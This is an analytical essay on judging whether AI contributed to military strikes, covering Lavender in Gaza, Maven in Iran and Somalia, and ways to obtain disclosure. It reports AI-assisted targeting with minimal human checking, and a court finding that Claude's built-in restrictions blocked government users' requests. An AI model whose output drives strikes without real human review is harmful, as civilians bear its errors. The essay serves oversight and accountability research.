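Elliott thinks both accounts of human review can be largely true. The military describes what the tools were designed to do and how the process is supposed to work, while the insiders describe how officers used the tools in the first weeks of the war. He notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second check. Its statement that directives require an independent examination is compatible with B.'s account if officers ignored the directives or a later order relaxed them. The two accounts cannot both be true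 if the military means that every target actually received such an examination.

Elliott also reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, consider the tools only a "very preliminary" part of the process. Mimran says lawyers and commanders sometimes reject a target that a machine proposed. A rejection would show that somebody looked at the file, but the reason could be expected civilian harm rather than doubt about the person's identity.

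RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems. An earlier RUSI commentary, *Israel's Targeting AI*, had judged it unlikely that the army was using an AI as sophisticated and autonomous as early reports implied. The later piece accepts that the reporting on Lavender challenged many of those assumptions. It adds that even a tool that only finds correlations would count as decision support, and that analysts would still need to know how it found them. It judges that Israel used AI to speed up and expand targeting, not to refine it. That judgement rests partly on an inference from the number of strikes and partly on the same six officers' testimony, so it adds little independent evidence about Lavender itself.

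### What the numbers show

Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours. Ten officers working eight-hour shifts could do it in three days. Spending an hour on each person would take 100 analysts about 46 working days. The army had hundreds of people in its targets division, though they also had other work. A proper review of every name would have been slow but possible, so the short check looks like a choice about priorities. One source who defended it said that "you don't want to invest manpower and time" in a junior militant. B.'s workload also fits this explanation, since 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes a day.

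The total of 206 hours assumes that somebody checked every name, which no source claims. The 20 seconds is the time one officer spent confirming that he had the right kind of person. It doesn't include the time people spent on tracking, estimating civilian harm and choosing a weapon.

If 10 percent of the 37,000 were errors, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This figure is less solid than it looks:

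- The sample was small. If it contained 300 people, chance alone could put the true error rate anywhere between about 6.6 and 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.
- The cut-off moved. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower ratings. The 3,700 would be about 0.16 percent of Gaza's population. If a lower cut-off caught twice as many uninvolved people and no more militants, 7,400 of 40,700 marks would be wrong, or 18 percent.
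- The check measured affiliation with Hamas. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training data, they may have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.
- A correct name could still lead to the wrong man. B. said that most mistakes happened because a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

The Guardian reports pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 people in Hamas's military wing. With a 10 percent error rate, Lavender would have correctly marked 33,300 people. Members of Islamic Jihad could explain the excess, but so could a broader definition of "operative" or a higher error rate.

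None of this shows how many people Israel struck, because being marked did not always lead to an attack. Sources said that the army would not use an expensive bomb on a junior suspect in a high-rise, and that for a time the limit of five civilian deaths ruled out striking many homes while the whole family was inside. B. said that "thousands" were killed, but did not say how many of them Lavender had marked.

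### The military's account in 2026

The IDF has since given a more detailed account. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, a web page first published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) confirms that it first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021. It says the system suggests buildings or other objects for an analyst to investigate, after which an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target and a commander decides whether to strike. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" and says an analyst may not identify a person as a target solely because that person is listed in it.

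The page is more careful than the reply to the Guardian and does not repeat the claim that the military uses no AI to predict who is a terrorist. The IDF denies on the page that the tools select targets autonomously, but this does not address the insiders' complaint that officers approved the output with almost no checking. The ban on relying "solely" on Lavender leaves open how much other evidence an analyst needs. The IDF refers to regulations "in force" without saying whether officers followed the same ones in October 2023.

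The page gives no error rate, review time or count of people in the database. It does not mention Where's Daddy? or cite any inquiry into how officers used these tools early in the war. The update confirms the Gospel's general role but gives no new evidence about the 20-second check.

### How to weigh an anonymous insider

Beneath Elliott's essay, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that anonymous sources may be biased or poorly informed, and that scholars should treat reporting based on them with extreme caution. Caution need not mean setting the testimony aside. An investigator can work through it as follows:

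1. Establish access. Record each witness's post and dates of service, and separate what the witness did or saw from what others told them.
2. Check independence. Count people instead of articles, and find out whether the witnesses served together or had read earlier coverage.
3. Look for specific details that could turn out to be false, such as dates, numbers and procedures, and compare them across witnesses.
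4. Consider motive. An admission against the speaker's own interest deserves more weight, but blaming a machine can also be an excuse.
5. Look for documents, especially ones that somebody produced before the dispute began.
6. Apply the result to one claim at a time, and put the official denial through the same steps.

The six Lavender witnesses had good access, but one reporter chose and interviewed them all, which makes their accounts less independent. The accounts are specific enough to reveal a contradiction about dates. The sources put the general approval of Lavender about two weeks into the war, and one said that the army added everyone it had marked to the tracking software a few weeks later. But E. said that mass strikes on junior suspects took place only in the first week or two. If he is right, many of those strikes came before the approval. The accounts may differ because the officers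 served in different places, and RUSI notes that procedures are believed to have varied between sectors and commanders. E. may also have misremembered.

The sources' motives are mixed. B. said he agreed to speak partly because he thought the bombing would endanger Israelis in the long run. Yet he also defended the software, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. The officer who added 1,200 names to the tracking list admitted to a serious decision of his own. The military has an interest in denying unlawful conduct, while Kochavi and the target bank's officials had an interest in making their new technology sound impressive. +972 had the lecture and its slides, but it published no target folder or strike record. The military describes its procedures at length but has not backed its account with files from the period.

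The military has confirmed that analysts use both the Gospel and Lavender. Lavender very likely uses machine learning, given the lecture and the testimony about its training data.

Contribution is also well supported in general, but it is harder to show for individual strikes. The military says, in effect, that the Gospel helps to produce targets, and the insiders describe Lavender doing the same for people. +972 names several senior commanders whom the army tried to kill, including Ayman Nofal and Wisam Farhat, but no source says that Lavender found them. A family bombed at home would need their relative's target folder to show that Lavender had marked him.

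There is no evidence that a machine carried out strikes on its own. +972 explains that when a marked man reached home, the software alerted an officer, who marked the house for the air force to bomb. B.'s description of this process, that the man "immediately became a target", makes it sound automatic.

Reliance is the hardest to judge, and the evidence for it depends heavily on B.'s account. He said he approved targets himself after checking nothing about their identity except their sex, which is close to reliance. Other sources described the same protocol, and one defended it. The military's directives and Mimran's statement that reviewers sometimes rejected proposals are evidence against reliance. The most reasonable reading is that officers relied on Lavender for many junior targets during part of late 2023. The case is much weaker for senior commanders, since the source who defended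 the short check thought verifying them was worth an officer's time. Logs showing which files each officer opened, and for how long, could confirm or refute B.'s account.

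## Inferring AI use from the pace and toll of strikes

Outsiders without access to logs or insiders can still count strikes and deaths, and some draw conclusions about AI from those counts. Some argue that an army hit so many targets so quickly that people alone could not have chosen them. Others compare civilian harm before and after a system was introduced and attribute the difference to the system. The 2026 US campaign in Iran is a good test of the first approach, and US strikes in Somalia are a good test of the second.

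### Too many targets for the staff

Operation Epic Fury, the US air campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, US forces struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Israel struck more than 750 others. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, put the American total at more than 11,000 by 28 March. CENTCOM's count had risen to more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day of the campaign.

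Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, compared the opening days of the Iran campaign with earlier wars in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026). In 100 hours, the United States and Israel reported hitting more targets than the US-led coalition against Islamic State had hit in its first six months. Airwars concluded from the pace that AI was probably helping to fill US target lists. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* stated as fact that AI had created the first day's target list.

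A staffing calculation shows why it is tempting to infer AI use from a fast pace of strikes. If a proper check takes an analyst two hours, a figure chosen only for illustration, then 1,000 targets need 2,000 hours of work, or 250 people each working one eight-hour shift. With fewer people working the same hours, each target gets less time.

| People, each working eight hours | Total analyst-hours | Time for each of 1,000 targets |
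|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16,000 | 16 hours |
| 250 | 2,000 | 2 hours |
| 50 | 400 | 24 minutes |
| 20 | 160 | under 10 minutes |

The largest and smallest teams in the table are real. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then ran the US agency that had taken over Project Maven, said that a 20-person targeting team using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person cell used for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also reports him saying that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work of reviewing those decisions, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. However, Whitworth was promoting his own agency's programme, and he was describing a whole software platform, so his comparison does not show how much machine learning contributed.

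The targeting work did not all have to be done on the first day of the Iran war. If 50 people had needed to do it all that day, they would have had to check each target in much less than two hours or use software for part of the job.

### Targets prepared years earlier

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening strikes followed "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning" against that set of targets, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. CSIS also writes that US forces were working from CENTCOM's long-standing target list. A full-time analyst works about 2,000 hours a year, so in the year before the war one person could have spent two hours on each of the 1,000 targets, and a team of twenty could have spent 40 hours on each.

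The later course of the campaign fits this explanation. After the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, and CSIS thinks one likely reason is that the original list had run out and new targets took time to identify and validate. The Israeli campaign in Lebanon in September 2024 slowed similarly, from 1,600 targets on the first day to 280 on a day later that week. But CSIS also mentions aircraft maintenance and tired crews, so the daily count partly reflects how many sorties an air force can fly.

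The number of targets that staff found during the war is a better measure for this purpose. On 8 April Caine said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets that had emerged in real time, according to LatestLY. At two hours each, about 105 such targets a day would require 210 analyst-hours, or about 26 people, which a large headquarters could easily provide. Time is the tighter limit, because a missile launcher may drive away long before two hours have passed. The interval between the first sighting of a target and the attack would therefore be more informative than the daily total, but outsiders seldom learn it. Even a very short interval would not prove AI use, because a drone crew might simply have seen the launcher and had a weapon ready.

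It is also unclear what the military counts as a target. Israel National News quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, as saying that US forces had struck nearly 2,000 targets with more than 2,000 munitions. At about one munition per target, some targets may have been single buildings or aim points within a larger base. If thirty hangars on one airfield were counted as thirty targets, the staffing estimate would overstate the effort, because most of the intelligence work would be the same for all of them. Airwars warns that militaries variously report targets, strikes or munitions, and that there is no standard ratio for converting between them.

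People may still have used machine learning to prepare the list. CENTCOM had used Maven for years before the war, and a model could have proposed some of the targets in 2024, for example. Old targets also need a fresh check before an attack because a building's use can change, as it had at the school in Minab. The pace of the attack does not show whether anyone rechecked the targets, but if 50 people had rechecked all 1,000 on the last day, they would again have had 24 minutes for each.

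For Iran, official statements are much better evidence that AI was used than the strike count is. DefenseScoop reported Cooper as saying that AI tools could cut processes from hours or days to seconds, while people made the final decisions. A CENTCOM spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Bloomberg, in a report reprinted by Jewish World Review, that AI did the initial screening of incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets.

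Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes, but that this does not establish that AI chose every target. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, had separate reporting that the military was using Maven in Iran. Even so, she told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that 1,000 targets in a day "doesn't have to be because of AI".

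The pace of strikes could be evidence of AI use in a campaign even without statements that AI was used. An investigator would need to know how many targets were new, how many people worked on them, and the minimum time a person would need for each one. If the work clearly required more hours than those people had, some automation would be likely, though not necessarily machine learning.

### How Maven reached Somalia

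The before-and-after comparison depends on knowing when a system arrived. Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, but operators did not use it steadily from then on.

Project Maven officially began in April 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work approved it. He had seen a demonstration of a model, trained by a start-up for $120,000, that put a white dot on drone video whenever a certain object appeared. Work wanted AI in the field by the end of the year. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that the team met the deadline by sending algorithms to Somalia to identify objects in drone footage. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a member knew a commander there and partly because a failure would attract less attention.

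The first algorithms assessed each frame of video separately, so the marks around objects flickered on and off. They also picked up everything. Analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using them. The team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work, and he persuaded them to try again and helped adjust the display. During a live raid, an algorithm found a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed, which won over some sceptics. Even so, Kraus reports, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

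### Civilian deaths before and after

On 18 November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept jointly published a study of what followed. In *Maven's dawn*, the version on Airwars' site, Shabibi (2026) writes that Maven arrived at Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces. The study compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after, using Airwars' record of strikes attributed to US forces in Somalia since 2007. The counts below come from the summary of the study in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike and the ratios are calculated from those counts.

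| Measure | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths came from a higher toll per strike.

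The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain, and chance alone could explain it. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If each strike is an independent event, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

Shabibi's conclusion is narrower than the headline in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. He finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He does not conclude that Maven caused the deaths, and he acknowledges other factors. His conclusion is sound, but these data would not reveal a benefit even if there had been one, because nobody knows how many civilians the same strikes would have killed without Maven. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to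 protecting civilians, but gave no figures that could settle the point.

### What else changed in Somalia

The main rival explanation is a change in the rules. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants (The Intercept, 2020). Donald Bolduc, a now-retired general who led US special operations in Africa at the time, said the burden of proof for who could be a target "changed dramatically". US Africa Command (AFRICOM) replied that his summary of the standards was inaccurate but would not describe them (The Intercept, 2019). The same article describes an Amnesty International report that blamed the broader mandate for incidents such as the killing of three civilian men on 12 November 2017, before Maven arrived.

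The rule change falls inside the study's "before" period, which contains about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones. Averaging them makes the difference from the following two years larger than it would be if the study compared only months under the same rules.

AFRICOM counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). If nearly all of the 35 came in the nine months after the rules changed, the pace was already about 3.9 a month, the same as in 2018, and so did not increase in Maven's first full year. The count rose to 63 in 2019. AFRICOM's counts are lower than Airwars', so the two series may not have moved together.

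The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. AFRICOM attributed the rise to Somali forces, which had become more active and better at gathering information that led to new targets. Any of these changes could increase the number of strikes even if no model were used to find targets.

Strike counts from later years also suggest that policy, rather than the availability of Maven, determined the number of strikes. *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that AFRICOM carried out 124 strikes in 2025, after Trump returned to office and loosened the rules again. The research organisation New America calculated that this was more than the total under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined. Strikes under Biden must therefore have averaged fewer than 31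 a year over his four years, even while Maven was improving and spreading through the US military.

Maven may still have contributed to the increase, because a system that finds more candidate targets helps a command carry out the additional strikes that looser rules allow. To separate the two effects, a researcher could compare the nine months of 2017 when the new rules applied but Maven was not yet in use with the months that followed. A list of the strikes that used Maven's detections would be better, because the researcher could then compare assisted and unassisted strikes from the same months. That comparison could still mislead if analysts used the software mainly in difficult cases. The number of assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which individual strikes used AI.

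### From a campaign to a single strike

Better statistics about a campaign would still not show whether a model was used in a particular attack. If records proved that a model had contributed to 90 percent of an army's targets, a bombed family would not know whether it had contributed to the strike that hit them. The share might also be very different for their kind of target, for example if the model found vehicles and analysts found houses. The figure also would not show how much the army relied on the model.

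The military itself may be unable to determine whether AI was used in a particular strike. CENTCOM told Airwars and The Independent that it had "no way of knowing" whether a 2024 strike that killed an Iraqi student was one of those an official had publicly linked to Maven.

A strike near the Syrian village of Barisha shows how long such information can stay hidden. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from a day's work at an olive press when helicopters attacked their vehicle. The friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and Barakat lost his right arm.

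NPR, the US public radio network, interviewed Barakat that year, but Maven's part in the raid became public only with Manson's book in 2026. According to Shabibi, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack. Shabibi identifies the vehicle as the one carrying Barakat.

If that account is right, presence and contribution are true of this strike, and machine engagement is false because a commander ordered the attack. Reliance remains open. The commander might never have considered the vehicle without the detection, but once he knew it was there, he may have had other reasons to think it was a threat. No count of strikes or deaths could have revealed any of this. The late disclosure also creates a problem for before-and-after studies, because a researcher who chose Syria in 2019 as an example of targeting without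 AI would have been wrong and had no way to find out.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation, but it never released the results.

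## Obtaining disclosure from governments and suppliers

The facts about the Barisha raid took years to emerge. To avoid a similar delay, an investigator can ask the military, a legislature, a court or the company that supplied the software. These sources differ in what they can compel, but none can provide information that nobody recorded.

### Whether there is a record to disclose

No military is publicly known to record whether machine learning contributed to each strike. CENTCOM apparently did not do so in 2024, judging by its answer about the Iraqi student's death. If a military never made such a record, a disclosure request cannot obtain it, whatever legal right the requester has.

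Target folders may still contain evidence of whether machine learning was used, and targeting software may log what its models detected and when. The US company Anthropic makes Claude Gov, a version of its language model Claude, for national security customers. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for prompts, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These scores might show that someone was using the model at a given time, but nothing public suggests that they are linked to particular targets.

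It helps to ask for specific records: the target folder, the model's detections at that location in the weeks before the attack, the software's name and version, and the time of each approval. An official asked whether the military used AI in a strike can truthfully answer that nobody knows, but that answer is harder to give about a folder that doctrine requires. Requesters should also ask the military early to preserve these records, in case it deletes logs on a schedule.

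### The official statement on Iran

Official statements are the easiest evidence to obtain, but the military chooses the wording. On 11 March 2026, Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM volunteered in a video that US forces were using advanced AI tools against Iran, where they had already hit more than 5,500 targets. According to DefenseScoop, he said the tools sifted large amounts of data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster, while people kept the final say.

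Cooper's statement confirmed that the military was using AI, but he did not define "AI" or name a system. The reports that the military was using Maven and Claude came from other sources.

His statement makes it likely that AI contributed to some targeting decisions, because he said that leaders used what the tools found. But he did not say that a model had proposed a target, or how many of the 5,500 involved the tools. He also did not rule out reliance, since a person can make the final decision and base it entirely on a model's output. He denied only one of the four claims, machine engagement, and gave no evidence for the denial.

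He was no more specific at a Pentagon briefing in April. The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* quotes him as saying that teams used AI "every single day" and that "humans are always in the loop", but neither statement shows how much the teams relied on it.

### Information requests and questions from legislators

Freedom-of-information laws let members of the public request government records. In the United States, an agency must search for existing records, but it does not have to create new ones or answer questions, and it can withhold classified material. The Intercept asked the Pentagon for records about Google's work on Project Maven and reported in 2019 that the Pentagon had found about 5,000 pages and withheld all of them.

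Requests for contracts, budgets, training material and policies are more likely to succeed than requests for target folders, because governments classify these documents less often. They mostly help to prove that a machine learning system is present. A training manual can also show which steps of the targeting process the system was meant to support, which helps an investigator decide what to request next.

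Legislators can go further by questioning ministers in public, receiving classified briefings and making reporting a condition of the defence budget. Committees of the US Congress can also issue subpoenas. However, the majority party usually controls the subpoenas, and members can't disclose what they learn in classified briefings.

Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth faced the question in March 2026 of whether the US military relied on AI targeting when it bombed a school in Iran. Representative Sara Jacobs was among those who raised the issue. The military confirmed that it was using AI tools in the campaign, but this does not establish whether it relied on them for this strike. The answer would be in the target folder, which remained secret, and perhaps in the military's inquiry into the strike, which critics have asked it to publish.

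### Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon

Courts can make officials produce documents and sworn statements, but only if judges will hear the claim. They may refuse to hear one from relatives of people killed in a strike. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit over a 2012 drone strike that killed two men in Yemen, because it considered the decision to attack a political question rather than a legal one. Judges are more likely to hear a claim from a supplier that has lost its contracts. Anthropic sued in March 2026 over its exclusion from military work, and the litigation brought out emails, a Pentagon memorandum and a description of how the military runs Claude, although the suit was not about any strike.

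The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov since March 2025 on terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn it asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Judging by the published terms, these two limits would not have stopped the military from using Claude for decision support, such as ranking targets for an officer to approve.

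On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He called its concerns "understandable" but said that the department had other suppliers and that suppliers would never hold a veto over it. Amodei publicly refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The war in Iran began the next day. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reports that US forces in that war used Claude within Maven to identify priority targets and help select munitions.

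The Pentagon gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model in the middle of an operation, that it wanted an approval role in operational decisions, and that it had become hostile in the press. He later said the claim about an approval role referred to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

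Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model first. Amodei had also offered to help the military move to another supplier. This answers the fear of sabotage well. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier able to withhold critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Anthropic's reply does less to answer that argument.

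The courts reached opposite results, partly because they were reviewing separate designations under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California struck down the designation made under section 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary might sabotage or subvert national security systems. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but she did not accept that it could punish Anthropic.

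On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk. The majority noted that restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They saw the case as a disagreement over a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not a punishment for speech, and held that balancing the risks was up to the President and the Secretary.

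On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

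Neither court had to decide whether Claude contributed to a strike. Lin's order mentions that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but it does not name the operation or describe what Claude did in it. The litigation therefore provides information about the supplier's access to its model but almost none about targets.

### What a supplier can see

If the Pentagon had kept the clause on lethal autonomous warfare, Anthropic would have had no way to check that the military was obeying it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limit was purely contractual. Anthropic hands over a trained model, which runs as a fixed copy. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts or read the risk scores. To change the model, it has to train a new one, which the military also tests before use. Anthropic also could not have confirmed from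 its own data whether US forces used Claude to pick targets in Iran.

A supplier can still limit use through training, because a model trained to refuse certain requests will also refuse them on a classified network. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. But a supplier that cannot see the network learns of a refusal only if the customer complains, and it learns nothing about the requests that the model accepted.

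What a supplier can see depends mainly on whose computers run the software.

| Where the software runs | What the supplier can see | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own cloud | Subscriptions, bills, storage volume, which services the customer uses | Stored files and their purpose, if it keeps to its privacy commitments |
| The customer's servers or another company's cloud | What it sold or licensed | How the customer uses it |
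| A classified network | The model it delivered, and any feedback from the customer | Prompts, answers and monitoring logs |

Suppliers also have a reason not to ask how their products are being used. The executive had asked another software vendor about the operation, and Michael listed this among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. The military may consider a supplier undependable if it raises doubts during an operation. Other companies could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to find out.

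### Microsoft's review of Israeli military use

Outsiders have the best chance of learning how a military uses machine learning when it runs on the supplier's own cloud, but only if the supplier agrees to investigate. In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) said it had found "no evidence to date" that the Israeli military had used its Azure cloud or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents, with help from an outside firm that it did not name. It acknowledged it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

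On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Seven weeks after the article, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. He said the company had disabled some of the services it provided to the ministry.

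The reviewers had looked only at Microsoft's own business records, not at the customer's data. Smith credited The Guardian, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft could not see because of its privacy commitments. Much of the evidence was presumably already in the company's files in May. The reviewers learned from the newspaper's article which unit, service and country to look at. A company's statement that it has found no evidence therefore carries little weight until someone has given the company a specific allegation to check.

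In May 2026 EFF (2026), a US digital rights group, and four other organisations asked Microsoft to publish its findings. Shareholders had rejected a proposal to assess Microsoft's human rights checks the previous December, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Microsoft then released its own account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the factual findings unchanged. In it, Microsoft promised stricter checks before national security contracts and described a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

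How the military used the data remains unknown. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that nobody examined the contents, and that the summary does not mention the reported departures of managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. The review neither confirmed nor refuted the account intelligence sources had given The Guardian that officers used the stored calls to prepare airstrikes and identify targets.

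Microsoft's records establish presence, meaning that the ministry had its AI services. These included language translation, which could contribute to a strike without proposing anyone as a target. For example, a machine-translated call might go into a suspect's target folder and help persuade the officer who approves the attack, but only the folder would show this. Microsoft also lost part of its limited view of the ministry's activity when it cut the ministry off, since the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

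### Proposals for regular reporting

Campaigners want governments to disclose such information without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. In a briefing for UN talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, Human Rights Watch calls for immediate transparency about the role of AI in the use of force and its effects on civilians. It also calls for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have met several conditions, including human control at a speed that users can cope with and *traceability*, the ability to follow an output back to the data and people behind it.

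Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, made a similar call in March. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) proposes that states stop using AI to recommend targets until there are international rules. The proposed rules would require traceability and oblige states to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any harm these cause. The rules would also give people a right to keep their personal data out of such systems.

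States have so far accepted much less. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* (West, 2024) examines a non-binding declaration on military AI that the United States drafted and 54 states had endorsed by then. The declaration calls for AI systems whose design and data are "auditable by their relevant defense personnel", so the auditors work for the same organisation as the users. National legislatures can make reporting compulsory. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 did this for autonomous weapons (section 1066) but not for decision support systems.

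| Proposal or rule | Who reports | What | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | States | The role of AI in their use of force, and its effects on civilians | Not specified |
| Guyot and Moyes | States | AI targeting functions in use, and harm caused | Not specified |
| Declaration examined by West | Developers of military AI, in effect | Methods, data sources, design and documentation | The state's own defence personnel |
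| Section 1066 | US defense secretary | Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, yearly until 2029 | Defence committees of Congress |

The two campaign proposals cover the right subject, but a government could claim to satisfy them with a statement like Cooper's. They also lack a recipient, a deadline and a format. Section 1066 has all three but covers only weapons. A bill could combine the two approaches by requiring the defence secretary to report each year how many struck targets a model contributed to, and how many of those strikes led to credible reports of civilian harm. A treaty could add an international recipient.

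### The objection that disclosure helps the enemy

Armed forces can object that an enemy would learn from such reports how to avoid detection. This objection is serious for some information. If an army revealed that its model finds launchers by the shape of their tracks, the enemy would sweep away the tracks. The objection is much weaker if the army discloses only that a model contributed to a past strike, because the enemy would learn little from that about how to hide from the next one.

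Delaying disclosure is one way to limit the danger. A report published a year after the strike cannot endanger the aircraft that carried it out. But the same model may still be in use, so delay works better for facts about the strike than for facts about the method. Delay also makes families wait, while witnesses forget or move away.

An army could instead publish totals. Suppose it reports 1,000 strikes in a quarter and says that a model contributed to 400 of them. Credible reports of civilian harm followed 24 of those 400 strikes (6 percent) and 18 of the other 600 (3 percent). The enemy would learn nothing about any one target, but outsiders could see a difference that needs explaining. The software might be the cause, or officers might be using it in crowded cities and working without it elsewhere. The totals would mean little unless the army defined "contributed" in advance, because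 it could shrink the 400 by counting only targets that a model had proposed first.

CENTCOM would find it hard to argue that totals are too dangerous to publish. Cooper gave the number of targets struck on the twelfth day of the war and in the same video praised the AI tools that helped. A count of the targets those tools contributed to, published a year later, would add little that Iran could use.

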